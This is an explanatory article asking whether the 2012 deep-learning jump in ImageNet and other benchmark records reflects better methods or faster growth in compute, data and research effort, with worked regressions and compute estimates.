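# Does the deep learning break in AI benchmark records survive adjustment for compute, data and research effort?

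## What changed in AI benchmark records around 2012?

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems that work in different ways, and they track the scores over time to measure how fast a field improves. The record, or state of the art, is the best score published up to a given date. A record series includes only systems that beat the previous record. For example, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, by default counts a model only if it did strictly better than every earlier release. Many benchmarks report an error rate, the share of test problems that a system gets wrong, so the record is the lowest rate.

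Plots in Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* show accuracy in object detection, speech recognition and image recognition starting to climb in 2012 or 2013. Object detection had barely improved for years before that. Deep learning took over in the same years. It means training neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple numerical units, and training feeds it examples and adjusts the connections between the units until its outputs are right. The change began a little earlier in speech recognition. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), three pioneers of deep learning, date its first slight win over a speech record to 2009 and Google's working version for voice search to 2012 in their retrospective *Deep Learning for AI*.

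It is hard to credit deep learning with the bend in benchmark records because its inputs also began to grow faster around 2012. These inputs are datasets, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model), and research effort (the people and attempts behind a record). A better method would have bent the records, but so would a method that was no better and received more of all three inputs, or one whose main advantage was that it made larger inputs worth using.

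The term "deep learning break" refers to the change in benchmark records around 2012, which could be a level shift or a slope change. A level shift is a one-time jump, after which the trend continues at its old slope. For example, a record that improves by two points a year might gain ten points in one year and then return to gaining two a year. A slope change is a lasting change in the yearly rate, such as from two points to five. A level shift leaves the field a fixed number of years ahead of its old schedule, while an increase in slope makes that lead keep growing.

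### The ImageNet competition

The best-documented case is the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a yearly competition in labelling photographs that began in 2010. The organisers describe it in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Entrants received about 1.2 million training photographs, each with one label from a list of 1,000 categories. (The older PASCAL contest had 20 categories and, in 2010, fewer than 20,000 images.) They then had to label test photographs, whose true labels the organisers kept secret from 2011 on. Because a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, each system could offer five labels per photograph. The top-5 error is the share of test photographs for which none of the five matched the true label.

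The winning errors below for 2010 to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and cover entries that used only the competition's training data. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), who won that year with a group of networks up to 152 layers deep.

| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error (%) | Fall in points | Fall as share of previous error |
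|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2 | – | – |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | 16.4 | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6 | 3.1 | 46% |

The 2010 and 2011 winners worked in stages, and people had designed the early stages by hand. The 2010 winner described small patches of each photograph with SIFT and LBP, two methods for turning local patterns of light and dark into numbers. It then re-coded those descriptions and passed them to a support vector machine, a standard method for separating categories. The 2011 winner and the 2012 runner-up used Fisher vectors, which condense all the patch descriptions in a photograph into one long list of numbers, and they also ended with a simple classifier.

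AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, had no hand-designed stages and learned everything from the raw pixel values. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million adjustable parameters in eight layers. Five of the layers are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filter at every position in the picture, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards (GPUs, chips developed for video games) and went through the training set about 90 times. To stop the network from memorising the photographs, the team trained it on shifted and mirrored copies and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each step. One such network reached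 an error of 18.2%, and averaging the predictions of five reduced it to 16.4%. The often-quoted 15.3% comes from an entry that also used some 15 million images from the wider ImageNet collection.

The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%. Chance cannot explain a ten-point gap on a test set this large. Russakovsky and colleagues put the 99.9% confidence interval at 16.0 to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7 to 26.7% for the runner-up. The runner-up also did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so without AlexNet the competition would have shown no progress in 2012.

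That last comparison needs some care, because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, after which they kept the list fixed. Russakovsky and colleagues regard the years as comparable because the scale of the task stayed the same. The jump is also about as large on the unchanged 2010 test set, whose labels were public by 2012. Krizhevsky and colleagues' network had an error rate of 17.0% on it, against 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best result published in between.

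The record after 2012 looks different depending on how gains are measured. In percentage points, the break looks mostly like a level shift, because the 2012 gain stands out and the later gains are smaller, though still larger than the one gain before it. As a share of the remaining error, the break looks like a change in slope. The fall in 2013 was somewhat smaller than the one in 2012, but those in 2014 and 2015 were larger, and the record never returned to anything like its old pace. The second measure seems more natural here, since an error rate cannot go below zero and falls in points must shrink as it gets close. But the old pace comes from a single interval, 2010 to 2011, which is too little data to say much about a slope.

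The record error rate also kept falling between competitions. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) reports an error of 4.94%, below the 5.1% that Russakovsky and colleagues had measured for a person who had practised the task. Five unpractised people who tried it for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) had a median error of 19%, and AlexNet was the first entrant to beat that. The record thus took about three years to go from the level of an unpractised person to that of a practised one.

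### How many years of progress was AlexNet worth?

AI Impacts, which searches the history of technology for sudden jumps, has also tried to measure this one. Its *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* expresses the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump is 3 years when measured by the raw error rate, 4 years by the logarithm of the error, and 6 years by its inverse (one divided by the error). All three are less than the ten years that AI Impacts was looking for.

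The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011 and by 9.4 points between 2011 and 2012. The second drop equals 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only one year had passed, so AlexNet arrived about 3 years early. The logarithm of the error fell 5.1 times as far in the second interval as in the first, and the inverse of the error rose 6.7 times as far, which makes AlexNet about 4 years early by the logarithm and 6 by the inverse. AI Impacts thinks the logarithm and the inverse are more plausible measures of steady progress, because going from 50% wrong to 49% should be easier than halving an error of 2%.

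The baseline for this estimate is weak, because the competition had run only twice before AlexNet and a single team's entry can change the result substantially. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the earlier trend entirely ambiguous. If the NEC team had not entered in 2010, the best entry that year would have been XRCE's, with an error of 33.6%, and the fall to 2011 would have been 7.8 points instead of 2.4. The same calculation would then put AlexNet 0.2 years ahead of the trend on the raw error, 0.7 on the logarithm and 1.5 on the inverse.

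Short data series are a common problem with AI benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, meaning that systems score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. A longer baseline would still not show what caused the 2012 jump, because measuring AlexNet's gain in "years of earlier progress" accounts only for time. If the 2012 winner used far more compute than the 2011 winner, part of the jump is what that compute would have produced anyway, and removing that part requires a calculation that includes inputs.

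### The input view and the method view

The input view is that the break mostly reflects faster growth in compute, data and research effort. Its best-known general statement is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, the methods that won in the end were general ones that could use more computation. Sutton says researchers tend to assume that their computing power will stay fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem. This helps for a while and then stops helping, while computation gets cheaper. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and computer vision, where SIFT features gave way to networks with little built-in knowledge beyond the idea of convolution. The stalled runner-up of 2012 fits this account well. However, the essay contains no measurements, and Sutton chose the cases.

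Krizhevsky and colleagues, who built AlexNet, made a similar point in 2012 when they wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, they added that neural networks had disappointed in the 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and hugely more computation than anyone had. Bengio and colleagues describe AlexNet as basically a convolutional network of the sort that Yann LeCun's group had been developing for many years, and call the labelled images and the efficient use of GPUs the keys to its victory. The labelled images came from outside deep learning. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Fei-Fei Li's team was hardly thinking about neural networks when it built ImageNet.

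On the method view, deep learning improved records by more than growth in inputs would have. Every team in the 2012 competition had the same 1.2 million photographs, so although more data may have been necessary for AlexNet's success, it cannot by itself explain the ten-point lead. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who answered Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, argues that deep learning still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved from designing features to designing the network's architecture. His example is convolution, which people built into these networks because they knew that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. He argues that a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

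Bengio and colleagues credit data and GPUs, but they also emphasize depth. They write that deep networks often do better on new examples than shallow ones of the same size, so it is "not simply a question of having more parameters". AlexNet provides a little evidence for this. Each of its convolutional layers held no more than 1% of the parameters, yet removing any one of the middle layers lowered accuracy by about two percentage points when only the first guess counted. So the arrangement of the parameters mattered as well as their number. The experiment cannot show how much of AlexNet's lead over the runner-up came from that arrangement.

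The same people appear on both sides, but the two sides partly overlap because some of AlexNet's new methods got more out of the same hardware. Krizhevsky and colleagues used a simpler response function for the units, the rectified linear unit. In a test on a small image benchmark, a network with these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with the traditional kind. They say they could not have experimented with such large networks without the change. The sixfold saving in training time could count as either a better method or more compute. Sutton also leaves room for both. In his account, computing power became plentiful, and somebody also had to find "a means" of using it.

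### Why forecasters care

If the method view is right, the next large jump may come from an idea, and a forecaster who watches only budgets and chip orders will miss it. AlexNet needed two graphics cards. Sutskever made this point in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that proving a new idea takes some compute but seldom the largest amount available. He doubted that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and expected research ideas to matter more again. (He also allowed that in the 1990s people had good ideas and could not show it, for want of larger computers.)

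If the input view is right, spending should predict progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) build such a forecast in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, measured in the time a human would need. Time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, along with compute. In their model, investment in compute also produces better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute delays new capabilities through both smaller training runs and slower research.

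An intermediate possibility is that deep learning was a level shift, a one-time gain equal to some years' progress, and that inputs account for most of what came after. A forecaster could then extrapolate from spending in ordinary years and would go wrong only when the next such method arrived.

The same problem has come up again. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with the leading laboratories' growing focus on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. How long the acceleration can last depends on whether it came from the idea of reasoning, which may or may not have more to give, or from the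 extra training, which requires the laboratories to keep raising the budget.

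## How fast did compute, data and research effort grow?

To separate the effect of better methods from that of larger inputs, we need yearly figures for each input before and after 2012. Training compute began to grow faster around 2010. Image datasets made a single large jump in size at about the same time, after which the ImageNet training set stayed the same size. But research effort in the ImageNet competition fell between 2010 and 2012 and rose only after AlexNet won.

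### Compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022, and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 21 months (95% confidence interval 17 to 29 months), which means it grew about 1.5 times a year. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0), or about 4.3 times a year. The later figure excludes a group of very large systems that companies began to train in late 2015, with 10 to 100 times the usual compute.

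The earlier rate is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Researchers got more compute in those decades mainly because chips improved. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues point out in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that the cost of running neural networks stayed largely stable over the same period.

The bend does not depend much on the choice of date or sample. If the second period starts in 2012 instead of 2010, compute doubled every 20 months before that date and every 5.7 months after it. Among systems that used more compute than any before them, it doubled every 20 months up to 2009 and every 7 months from 2009 to 2016, though those figures are based on ten and seven systems respectively. Vision systems alone doubled their compute every 6 months after 2009. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 as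 the start because researchers were already training large models on GPUs by then, and deep networks had begun to set records on smaller tasks such as reading handwritten digits.

They also found that the slope of the compute trend changed at the transition, but compute did not jump. A smooth rise in compute can change the slope of a benchmark record, but it cannot by itself cause a ten-point drop in error from one year's competition to the next. Compute could explain that drop only if AlexNet used far more of it than its rivals, and a trend for the whole field cannot show whether it did.

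Researchers estimate a system's compute in two ways, and OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* works through both for AlexNet. The first is to count operations. Passing one photograph through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each two operations. Working out how to adjust the network's connections takes about twice as many operations as the pass, which triples the total. Multiplying by 1.2 million photographs and 90 rounds of training gives just under 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

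The second method is to multiply chip time by speed. AlexNet's two graphics cards ran for about five and a half days, and each could perform at most 1.58 trillion operations a second. Programs never reach that maximum, so OpenAI assumed a utilisation (the share of the maximum achieved) of one third. The result is again about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two methods agree this well because Krizhevsky and colleagues reported the details. OpenAI generally aimed to be right within a factor of two or three for systems after 2012, and only within a factor of ten for older ones.

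### Why the 3.4-month figure changed

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gave the best-known estimate, that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. That is much faster than the rate Sevilla and colleagues later found. OpenAI's estimate was based on about 15 systems, the latest of which were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs for which DeepMind used far more compute than was usual at the time.

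Using 31 systems from the same years, Sevilla and colleagues estimated a compute doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's estimate was fairly accurate for the period it covered. Growth then slowed, and GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Extending the data to 2022 is enough to raise the estimated doubling time to 5.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues favour a different explanation for the gap between this figure and OpenAI's. They suggest that the very large systems form a separate trend, which OpenAI mixed with the ordinary one, but they are not confident in the distinction.

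Even the revised rate depends on the period chosen. With the largest systems left out, compute doubled every 4.5 months up to December 2017 and every 4.2 months afterwards, but every 5.7 months over the two periods together. Growth can be faster in each period than overall only because the second trend line starts well below where the first ends. This suggests that the mix of systems in the sample changed, and that "four to six months" is a better summary than 5.7.

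These differences compound quickly. Between the 2012 and 2015 competitions, a doubling time of 3.4 months implies about 1,500 times more compute, and one of 5.7 months about 80 times more. Compute for the image classifiers in OpenAI's worked examples grew more slowly than either rate. One AlexNet network took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and one ResNet network, three years later, took about 10¹⁹, a little over 20 times as much. That is a doubling about every eight months. An adjustment of the ImageNet record should therefore use the compute of ImageNet systems, because the trend for the whole field would overcorrect.

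### What GPUs added

According to Thompson and colleagues, moving neural networks from ordinary processors to GPUs made them 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012. At the old doubling time of about 20 months, a 35-fold gain would have taken more than eight years. A field can make that switch only once, and most of the growth after 2012 came from running more machines for longer. NoisyStudent, an image classifier from 2019, trained for about as many days as AlexNet, but on about 1,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips instead of two GPUs.

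The switch to GPUs gave researchers a roughly one-time increase in the compute they could afford, and rising budgets then made it grow faster. The one-time increase does not appear as a jump in Sevilla and colleagues' data, presumably because researchers switched at different times, with some training convolutional networks on GPUs as early as 2006.

Other methods could use GPUs too. Researchers had trained support vector machines on them by 2008, and Russakovsky and colleagues note that the winner of ImageNet's 2011 object localization contest also trained them this way. Using GPUs therefore does not by itself distinguish AlexNet from its rivals, but how much each method could gain from them might.

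### Data

The PASCAL contest's dataset grew slowly, from 19,737 images in 2010 to 21,738 in 2012. The first ImageNet competition, in 2010, had 1.46 million images including those for testing, 74 times as many as PASCAL that year. ImageNet's training set then hardly changed, going from 1.26 million images in 2010 to 1.23 million in 2011 and 1.28 million from 2012 on.

The jump in data came two years before the break in the record, so the hand-designed systems that won in 2010 and 2011 also benefited from it. A series running from PASCAL to ImageNet would need an adjustment for data where it switches benchmarks. Within the ImageNet competition, the data needs almost no adjustment if entries that used outside photographs are excluded. Those entries gained fairly little from the extra data. Clarifai, the 2013 winner, used it to reduce its error from 11.7% to 11.2%.

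The number of images is also a crude measure. TinyImages, a collection from 2008, had 80 million pictures, far more than ImageNet, but they were only 32 pixels wide and nobody had checked the labels by hand. Google's private collection JFT-300M, described in 2017, had some 300 million images, but software had assigned the labels. When a network trained on a private collection like this before setting a later ImageNet record, ImageNet's figure of 1.28 million images is too low for its training data.

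### Research effort

Research effort is the hardest of the three inputs to define. The ImageNet competition provides counts of both teams and entries, which differ because a team could submit several versions of its system. The team counts below come from Russakovsky and colleagues. The entry counts come from the organisers' slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC 2010-2017)*, by Russakovsky, Li and colleagues. The compute figures come from OpenAI, and each covers one network.

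| Year | Training images (millions) | Teams | Entries | Compute of one leading network (10¹⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1.26 | 11 | 35 | – |
| 2011 | 1.23 | 4 | – | – |
| 2012 | 1.28 | 6 | 29 | 4.7 (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 1.28 | 24 | 81 | 5.3 (Zeiler and Fergus) |
| 2014 | 1.28 | 36 | 123 | 85 (VGG, runner-up) |
| 2015 | 1.28 | – | 157 | 100 (ResNet) |

Fewer teams took part in 2012 than in 2010, so a surge of effort within the competition cannot explain AlexNet's result. The number of teams rose from 6 to 24 the year after AlexNet. Part of that increase came from a new contest in detecting every object in a picture, but 18 of the 24 teams entered the original classification contest, three times as many as the year before.

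Matthew Zeiler won in 2013 under the name Clarifai, cutting the record error by 29%. He had developed his approach with Rob Fergus on a network that took hardly more compute than AlexNet. The comparison is rough because the winning entry, like AlexNet's, averaged several networks, but compute per network did not rise sharply until 2014.

The number of people involved is another measure of research effort. The organisers' lists of contributors contain 46 names for 2010, 17 for 2011, 25 for 2012 and about 100 for 2013. But the winning team had 12 members in 2010, then 2, 3, 1 and 8 in the next four years. By that measure, the effort behind the record shows no trend. Team size also leaves out the earlier work a team built on, which in AlexNet's case included many years of research on convolutional networks outside the competition.

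Submissions to computer vision conferences, a measure of research effort across the field, grew later still. Paper Copilot, a site that collects conference statistics, lists 1,629 submissions to the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2013, 1,698 in 2015, 2,143 in 2017, 4,303 in 2019 and 8,620 in 2023. Submissions to CVPR, another large conference, grew from 2,123 in 2015 (Paper Copilot, *CVPR 2015 Venue Overview*) to 5,160 in 2019 (IEEE Computer Society). These counts start after the break, so they can't be used to calculate growth before it.

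Between 2013 and 2015, ImageNet entries nearly doubled, while submissions to one of the field's main conferences rose by 4%. Either count could be used to measure research effort. Estimates of research productivity, such as those by the economist Tamay Besiroglu, divide progress by effort, so they depend on which count is used.

### Errors in the input series

An error that multiplies every estimate in a series by the same factor does not affect the growth rate. If every compute estimate were twice the true value, for example, the logarithms would all shift by the same amount. Errors that changed around 2012 are more serious, because they can create a false bend in an input's growth or hide a real one.

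Hand-engineered systems are the most likely source. OpenAI's worked examples include no such systems from computer vision, so the compute column above has no entries for 2010 and 2011. The usual method of counting compute also fits these systems badly. It multiplies the number of operations in a pass through a network by the number of passes in training, but a system built on SIFT features used much of its computation to describe the photographs before any learning began. Sevilla and colleagues have only 19 systems from before 2010, about one for every three years. Without a compute figure for the 2011 winner, nobody can say how much of the 2012 jump in accuracy came with a jump in compute.

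The estimates also normally cover only the final training run, although researchers usually train many versions of a system and seldom report the failures. The estimate can be too low even for the successful entry. AlexNet's winning entry averaged five networks, so its training took about five times the compute shown in the table. The estimates treat the search for a design inconsistently. They include only the last design when a person tries out several by hand. But for neural architecture search, a 2017 method in which a program does the searching, OpenAI counts all 12,800 networks that the program tried, and the total is some 4,000 times AlexNet's.

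Sevilla and colleagues included a system as a milestone only if it improved on the state of the art and was notable in some way, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. The sample therefore leaves out systems that used a great deal of compute and achieved little, which makes compute look like a more reliable route to progress than it was. Sevilla and colleagues expect that a larger sample would lengthen compute's doubling time before 2010 slightly and shorten the recent one, so growth in compute may have accelerated a little more than they estimated.

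Training compute is hard to estimate for current systems because developers keep it secret. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute behind the company's Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That figure includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One reply to the post adds that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

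Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months* puts Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023, at 100 million times AlexNet's compute, or about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute used for leading models had kept doubling every six months, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026. Most Claude models used less than a thirtieth of that. On this rough comparison, an analyst who filled in missing compute figures from the trend would have overstated the growth in compute, and so credited compute with progress that came from better methods.

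### What random error does to a coefficient

Random errors in compute estimates bias an adjustment for inputs even when they are as often too high as too low. The adjustment uses compute to predict benchmark error, and some systems that appear to have used a lot of compute will be ordinary systems whose compute was overestimated. Their results will be ordinary too, which makes compute look less useful than it is. Sevilla and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they use the date, which is known, to predict compute. Errors in compute then make the growth rate less certain without pushing it up or down.

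In the simplest case, with compute as the only explanatory variable and errors unrelated to its true value, the size of this effect is

estimated coefficient = true coefficient × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true logarithm of compute across systems, and E is the variance of the errors in it. Suppose true compute typically varies by a factor of ten, so V is 1 in base-ten logarithms. If the estimates are typically off by a factor of two, E is about 0.09 and the coefficient is 8% too small. If they are off by a factor of ten, which OpenAI says is possible for older systems, E is 1 and the coefficient is half its true size.

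The coefficient on compute shrinks more when the regression also includes the date, as a test for a break must. The regression can then estimate the effect of compute only from the variation that the date does not predict. In the fits by Sevilla and colleagues, the date accounts for roughly 60 to 80% of the variation in compute. At 80%, V falls from 1 to 0.2 while the errors stay as large as before. An error of a factor of two now shrinks the coefficient by about 30%, and an error of a factor of ten shrinks it by more than 80%.

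Because compute grew faster after 2012, the regression's post-2012 term will absorb much of the progress that is not attributed to compute in this way, and the deep learning break will look larger than it was. Random error in the inputs therefore favours the method view, even if the errors are not biased in either direction.

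## How is a record adjusted for inputs and tested for a break?

A single regression can adjust a record for its inputs and estimate the break at the same time. It predicts the record error from the date and from the inputs behind each record:

ln(error) = a − b × time − s × post − d × post × (time − 2012) − β × ln(compute) − γ × ln(data) − ρ × ln(effort) + noise

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and "post" is 0 before 2012 and 1 from 2012 on. Because of the minus signs, a positive coefficient means a lower error. The constant a sets the starting level, b is the yearly improvement before 2012 that the inputs do not account for, s is the level shift, and d is the slope change. The scaling exponent β is the percentage fall in error that goes with a one per cent rise in compute. The coefficients γ and ρ are the equivalents for data and research effort.

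s and d describe the raw break if an analyst leaves out the three input terms, and the input-adjusted break if the analyst includes them. After adjustment, at least one of s and d should stay large if the method view is right, and both should shrink to almost nothing if the input view is right.

The regression has seven coefficients, but the ImageNet competition had only six winners between 2010 and 2015. The size of the training set hardly changed, so researchers can drop its coefficient, γ, but the remaining six can still fit six points perfectly whatever the truth is. Researchers therefore have to add systems that never held the record or take some coefficients from other sources.

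### Why the score goes in as a logarithm

Gains in percentage points shrink as a record nears 100%, so a regression on raw accuracy would find a slowdown even if researchers were still removing the same share of the remaining errors every year. Using the logarithm of the error avoids this, because it has no lower limit and equal drops in it are equal percentage cuts in the error.

Log error works badly when accuracy is low. A system that goes from 1% to 2% of problems right has doubled its score, but its error has only fallen from 99% to 98%. The log odds, ln(accuracy ÷ error), treat both ends of the scale alike, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 98% to 99%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses log odds to combine 38 benchmarks. It gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that the log odds of a score are proportional to the gap between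 the two. Guessing complicates this, since random answers to four-option questions are right 25% of the time on average. For one benchmark with this problem, Epoch AI first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero and the best attainable score as one.

For ImageNet, the choice between log error and log odds hardly matters, because the 2010 winner already got 72% of the photographs right. The yearly rate of improvement rose by 0.42 in log error and by 0.43 in log odds. The choice matters more for a record that starts at low accuracy. If a record starts at 10% accuracy and gains a steady 0.5 a year in log odds, its log error falls by 0.12 a year over the first four years and by 0.34 a year over the next four. An analyst who used log error would conclude that progress had nearly tripled in speed, even though the yearly gain in log odds stayed the same.

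Scales without an upper limit can be uneven too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AIs to re-examine the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If a series of models improved steadily, its progress would seem to speed up while its time horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes.

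### Three ways to adjust for compute

The simplest adjustment divides the yearly gain by the number of times compute doubled that year. Between 2010 and 2011, the log of the winning ImageNet error fell by 0.09. Compute across the field was doubling about 0.6 times a year before the break, so the log error fell by 0.15 per doubling. Between 2012 and 2015, the log error fell by 0.51 a year while compute doubled about twice a year, which is a fall of 0.25 per doubling. The yearly gain rose almost sixfold, but the gain per doubling rose by only 70%.

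Measuring progress per doubling of compute makes the break look small, but it also attributes all the progress in both periods to compute. If methods improved in a year when compute stayed flat, the gain per doubling would be infinite.

A regression that includes the inputs as explanatory variables, or covariates, avoids that assumption because it allows error to fall over time even if compute does not grow. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) does this for ImageNet, with an equation based on neural scaling laws, the regular curves that relate a network's error to its compute and data. This method requires input figures for many systems, and the inputs must vary in ways the date does not predict.

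An analyst can also hold the score fixed and compare how much compute each method needs to reach it. If an older method needs 100 units of compute to get the error down to 20% and a newer one needs 25, the newer method has a compute-equivalent gain of four. An analyst who can train both methods can measure the gain directly, without assuming an exponent. But the older method may never reach the chosen score, and the gain depends on which score the analyst picks. A method that helps only in large training runs will show no gain at a score that is easy to reach.

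The last two approaches are closely related. If the same exponent applies to both methods, then

compute-equivalent gain = exp(fall in log error at equal compute ÷ β)

Because the exponent β is usually small, a modest difference in error corresponds to a large factor in compute. If β is 0.11 and a new method makes 10% fewer errors than an old one at equal compute, the old method would need 2.6 times the compute to match it. Using too low a value of β therefore overstates how fast methods improved.

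### Why compute and the break are hard to separate

Suppose that log compute followed one straight line before 2012 and a steeper one afterwards:

ln(compute) = p + g₁ × time + (g₂ − g₁) × post × (time − 2012) + v

Here p sets the starting level, g₁ and g₂ are the yearly growth rates before and after the bend, and v is the amount by which a particular system lies above or below the trend. Substituting this into the regression, with data and effort held constant, and collecting the terms that contain post × (time − 2012) gives

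raw slope change = d + β × (g₂ − g₁)

The bend in the record equals the input-adjusted slope change, d, plus the scaling exponent, β, times the change in compute growth, g₂ − g₁. The benchmark gives the bend and the compute estimates give g₂ − g₁, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, d and β. If every system lay exactly on the compute trend, every value of β would fit the record equally well, each with its own value of d. A supporter of the input view could then pick the β that makes d zero, and the data would provide no evidence against that choice.

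All the information about β therefore comes from v. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the regression gives exactly the same β as a two-step procedure in which the analyst removes everything the time terms predict from both log error and log compute, then regresses what is left of log error on what is left of log compute. The estimate thus depends on whether systems with unusually high compute for their date also had unusually low error for their date.

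This is collinearity, in which two explanatory variables move so closely together that a regression cannot separate their effects. Its severity is usually measured with the variance inflation factor, 1 ÷ (1 − R²), where R² is the share of one variable's variation that the others predict. Collinearity multiplies the standard error of that variable's coefficient by the square root of this factor.

Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, gives an extreme example from climate science. Over the 672 months from 1970 to 2025, a straight trend, t, has a correlation of 0.9988 with a gently accelerating one, t × log(t). The variance inflation factor is 405, so the standard error on the acceleration is about 20 times what it would be if the two trends were uncorrelated. Compute is less closely tied to the date, which accounts for about 60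 to 80% of its variation in the fits by Sevilla and colleagues. That makes the standard error about 1.6 to 2.2 times as large. But compute can follow the date much more closely in a short series of records, and if the date accounted for 99% of its variation, the standard error would be ten times as large.

Adding controls can reveal a change in trend as well as hide one. Without controls for El Niño and solar activity, Vera-Valdés found no significant acceleration in any of 2,160 tests on successively longer stretches of the temperature record, after correcting for the number of tests. With the controls, the acceleration was detectable in three of the five temperature datasets. El Niño comes and goes, so controlling for it mostly removes noise. But compute grew faster just when the AI benchmark record did, so controlling for it can remove the change the analyst is looking for.

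The departures from trend are also poor evidence, because errors in the compute estimates end up in v and researchers may have given extra compute to methods that already looked promising.

One remedy is to estimate the exponent from data outside the series. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for language models, because their compute and algorithms have improved together. It compares models within each of three Meta families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). The four models in each family share a training recipe but differ in size, so differences in capability within a family should come from compute. Across the families, capability rises by an average of 0.168 units for each unit of log compute. After subtracting the effect of compute at that rate, the paper finds that the best models still gained 0.297 units of capability a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential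 gives about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell to about a sixth every year.

That estimate also depends heavily on the borrowed slope. The first family's slope of 0.18 implies a yearly gain by a factor of 5, the second's 0.20 implies a factor of 4, and the third's 0.12 implies a factor of 20. The third slope is more suspect, according to the paper, but there is no strong reason to drop it. With statistical uncertainty included, the factor ranges from 1, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50.

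### The calculation for ImageNet

There are too few ImageNet winners for the full regression, but an outside estimate of the exponent relating error to compute allows a rough adjustment. Thompson and colleagues estimated it at 0.11 from deep networks tested on ImageNet, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.14. At 0.11, doubling compute reduces the error by about 7%, and halving the error takes about 500 times the compute.

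The log error fell by 0.089 a year from 2010 to 2011 and by 0.505 a year from 2012 to 2015, so the raw slope change is 0.417. Compute growth across the field rose from about 0.6 to 2 doublings a year, an increase of 1.4 doublings, or 0.97 in natural logarithms. Multiplying this by the compute exponent of 0.11 gives 0.107, about a quarter of the slope change. The exponent would have to be 0.43 for compute to explain all of it.

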